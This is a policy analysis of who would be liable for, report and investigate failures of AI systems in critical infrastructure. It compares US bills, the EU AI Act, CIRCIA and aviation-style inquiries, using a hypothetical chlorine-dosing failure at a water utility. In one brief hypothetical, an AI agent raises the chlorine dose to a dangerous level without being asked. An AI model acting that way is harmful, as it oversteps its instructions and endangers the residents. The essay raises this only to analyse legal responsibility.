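The draft SAFE AI Act would place more of the loss on developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that its liability regime, which they call ambitious, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block dangerous models. Its sponsors are Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), their November announcement of their outline, emphasised incident reporting, civil penalties and states' freedom to adopt stronger rules, and did not mention liability.

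How much the clause would help in infrastructure depends on its final wording. Suppose a utility uses an agent built on a frontier model, and the agent raises the chlorine dose to a dangerous level without anyone asking it to. The developer would probably be liable, because the residents are third parties and the change was an unintended action. If the model only recommends the dose and an operator enters it, the developer could say that a person took the action. The chlorine estimator could hurt the same people, but a bill about frontier AI would probably not cover it because it is a small predictive model from a specialist firm.

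Even if Congress passed the bill soon, most of its measures would not start for 18 months. A separate draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has published two model bills that treat operators differently. Its product liability bill would allow courts to hold developers, distributors and the companies that use a model "jointly and severally liable". An injured resident could collect the whole sum from any one of them, and the companies would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. This protects the resident if one company is bankrupt, though a utility with good insurance could have to pay first. The institute's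 strict liability bill covers only catastrophic harm and exempts operators and infrastructure providers. Both bills would void contract terms that shift a frontier developer's liability to its customers.

Exempting operators goes too far in a case like the chlorine failure, since only the utility can sample the water. If a developer had to pay for everything, the utility would have less reason to take samples. The joint approach suits infrastructure better, provided the utility's share depends on how well it did its own tasks.

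The Institute for Law & AI considers the risk of discouraging innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, but replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good answer if courts measure the harm correctly and developers can collect most of the value they create. But a dosing model may prevent illnesses in a hundred towns while its developer gets only a licence fee, so full liability could drive a useful product off the market.

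Others want a narrower role for the courts. A comment published on Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that contracts can deal with some harms to third parties and that people who worry about AI safety underrate contracts. This is partly true in infrastructure. A state could require a utility to buy insurance as a condition of its permit, and the insurer could then demand an independent chlorine sensor. The comment concedes that contracts do not address catastrophic harm. They are also weak when the parties who sign them risk little, as when a utility whose liability is capped buys from a supplier whose contract limits its own liability.

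### How the European Union divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties before a failure occurs. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

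| | Provider (the estimator's developer) | Deployer (the utility) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test accuracy, write instructions and assess whether the system complies | Assign trained people to oversee it |
| During use | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
| After a serious incident | Report to the authorities and investigate | Inform the provider and the authorities |

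This fills several of the gaps in the American chlorine case. The developer would have to keep monitoring the model after selling it, and could notice the pattern if several towns reported errors. A utility that substantially modifies a system can become its provider and take on those duties too, so neither side can easily avoid them by blaming the other's changes.

The estimator might still not count as a safety component. The act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health, which fits a model that controls disinfection. But an explanatory passage describes safety components in critical infrastructure as protecting a system without being necessary for it to function. A developer could therefore argue that the estimator is part of ordinary dosing and that only the alarm is a safety component. Providers of safety components in critical infrastructure also assess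 their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Systems on the market by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. Because plants keep equipment for decades, some private utilities could still be running exempt systems well into the 2040s.

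The AI Act does not provide for compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to do so but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the chain of companies behind an AI system. A revised product liability directive fills some of these gaps. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a product obviously malfunctions in normal use, a court must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for American negligence law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a utility would still depend on its contract for compensation.

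### Whether anyone has to report the failure

Someone outside the plant has to learn of a failure before anyone can explain it. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duty for operators has not begun. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Many commenters had asked for the proposal's scope to be narrowed. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

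Once the rule takes effect, operators will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe it occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The 2024 proposal covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people, so it would have included the town's utility.

A failure with no attacker would probably not count as a cyber incident, which Congress defined as an event that jeopardises information or a computer system "without lawful authority". A utility has to report an intruder who feeds false readings to the estimator, but probably not an estimator that drifts, because the utility authorised its use. A faulty update from the supplier is probably outside the definition too, since the supplier had permission to send it. CISA could clarify this with examples in the final rule, but it cannot change the definition.

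An operator may not know which of these has happened. The reporting deadline depends on a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it may never begin to run for a utility that assumes the model is merely inaccurate, even if an intruder was involved. The Congressional Research Service notes that reporting can have reputational, legal or regulatory consequences for an operator, which also gives the utility reasons not to look closely.

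CISA's voluntary form has the same emphasis. In a version released in November 2026, CISA asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, as Mascellino reports, and uses a standard vocabulary to describe attackers' behaviour. This should help it connect related attacks. But a utility would have trouble completing the form to report a bad chlorine estimate, and CISA would have trouble matching that report with one from another town.

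Other reporting laws cover incidents that involve no attacker. The EU's AI Act covers malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers will have 15 days to report most of these, and two days for disruptions of infrastructure. California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, according to the text published by CounselStack. The California law would not cover the estimator, which is far too small to be a frontier model.

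Congress did encourage honesty in one respect, by keeping CIRCIA reports out of court and barring regulators from basing enforcement on them. The plant's original records remain available to the people harmed. The White House task force could use these rules as a model in its talks on protecting operators that report, because they remove a penalty for reporting without excusing the operator from paying for the damage.

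### Who would investigate

Suppose the same supplier's forecasting software failed during one hot week at several water utilities, a grid operator and a hospital. The state would investigate the water systems, and NERC would look at the grid. State inspectors or an accrediting body might visit the hospital, and FDA would probably stay out because the software is not a medical device. CISA could bring the agencies together, but it could not make the supplier hand over its training data or test results. Each investigation might correctly conclude that its operator had relied on a bad forecast, yet still not find out why the forecast was bad.

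Existing federal investigators cover only parts of the problem. The Chemical Safety Board deals with accidental releases into the air, so it would be more likely to investigate a chlorine gas leak than water with too little chlorine. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes and pipeline accidents, but not failures at waterworks. In 2022 DHS set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, partly modelled on the NTSB, to review significant cyber incidents. It had no power to compel evidence. DHS dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into telephone companies.

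Aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from deciding who pays for it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand documents and testimony, and it can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules because it is independent of the FAA, which regulates airlines. The manufacturer and the airline contribute engineers to the investigation, but lawyers and insurers cannot take part. Courts cannot admit the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in suits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide mistakes. Pilots and mechanics can also report errors confidentially to a system run by NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

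The investigation of the October 2018 crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX shows how such an inquiry handles a failure with many contributors. Software pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high, much as the chlorine controller acted on one bad estimate. Indonesian investigators, with help from the NTSB, listed nine contributing factors, which no single organisation could have identified from its own records. They found that Boeing had designed the software to rely on a single sensor, a workshop in Florida had probably miscalibrated the sensor, the airline had not properly dealt with faults on earlier flights, and the crew's manuals contained no information about the software.

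Investigators published their final report a year after the first 737 MAX crash. By then, a second 737 MAX had crashed in Ethiopia. The same software was involved in both crashes, which killed 346 people in total. Even a good investigation can take too long to prevent the next failure if no one has the power to suspend use of a suspect system in the meantime. Aviation regulators had that power and eventually grounded the aircraft. No American agency could order every utility, power company and hospital to switch off one supplier's forecasting software, though the utilities could do it themselves if someone warned them.

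AI failures would also be harder to notice and reconstruct than plane crashes, which are obvious and involve airliners that must carry recorders. A model's chlorine estimate can drift for months, and the plant may have kept no record of what the model received or produced. The supplier may have since replaced the model on its servers, leaving investigators without the version that failed. The EU's AI Act will require providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect the investigation. An American regulator or a large customer could get some of the same benefit by requiring suppliers to keep every version they release, which would take very little storage for a small predictive model.
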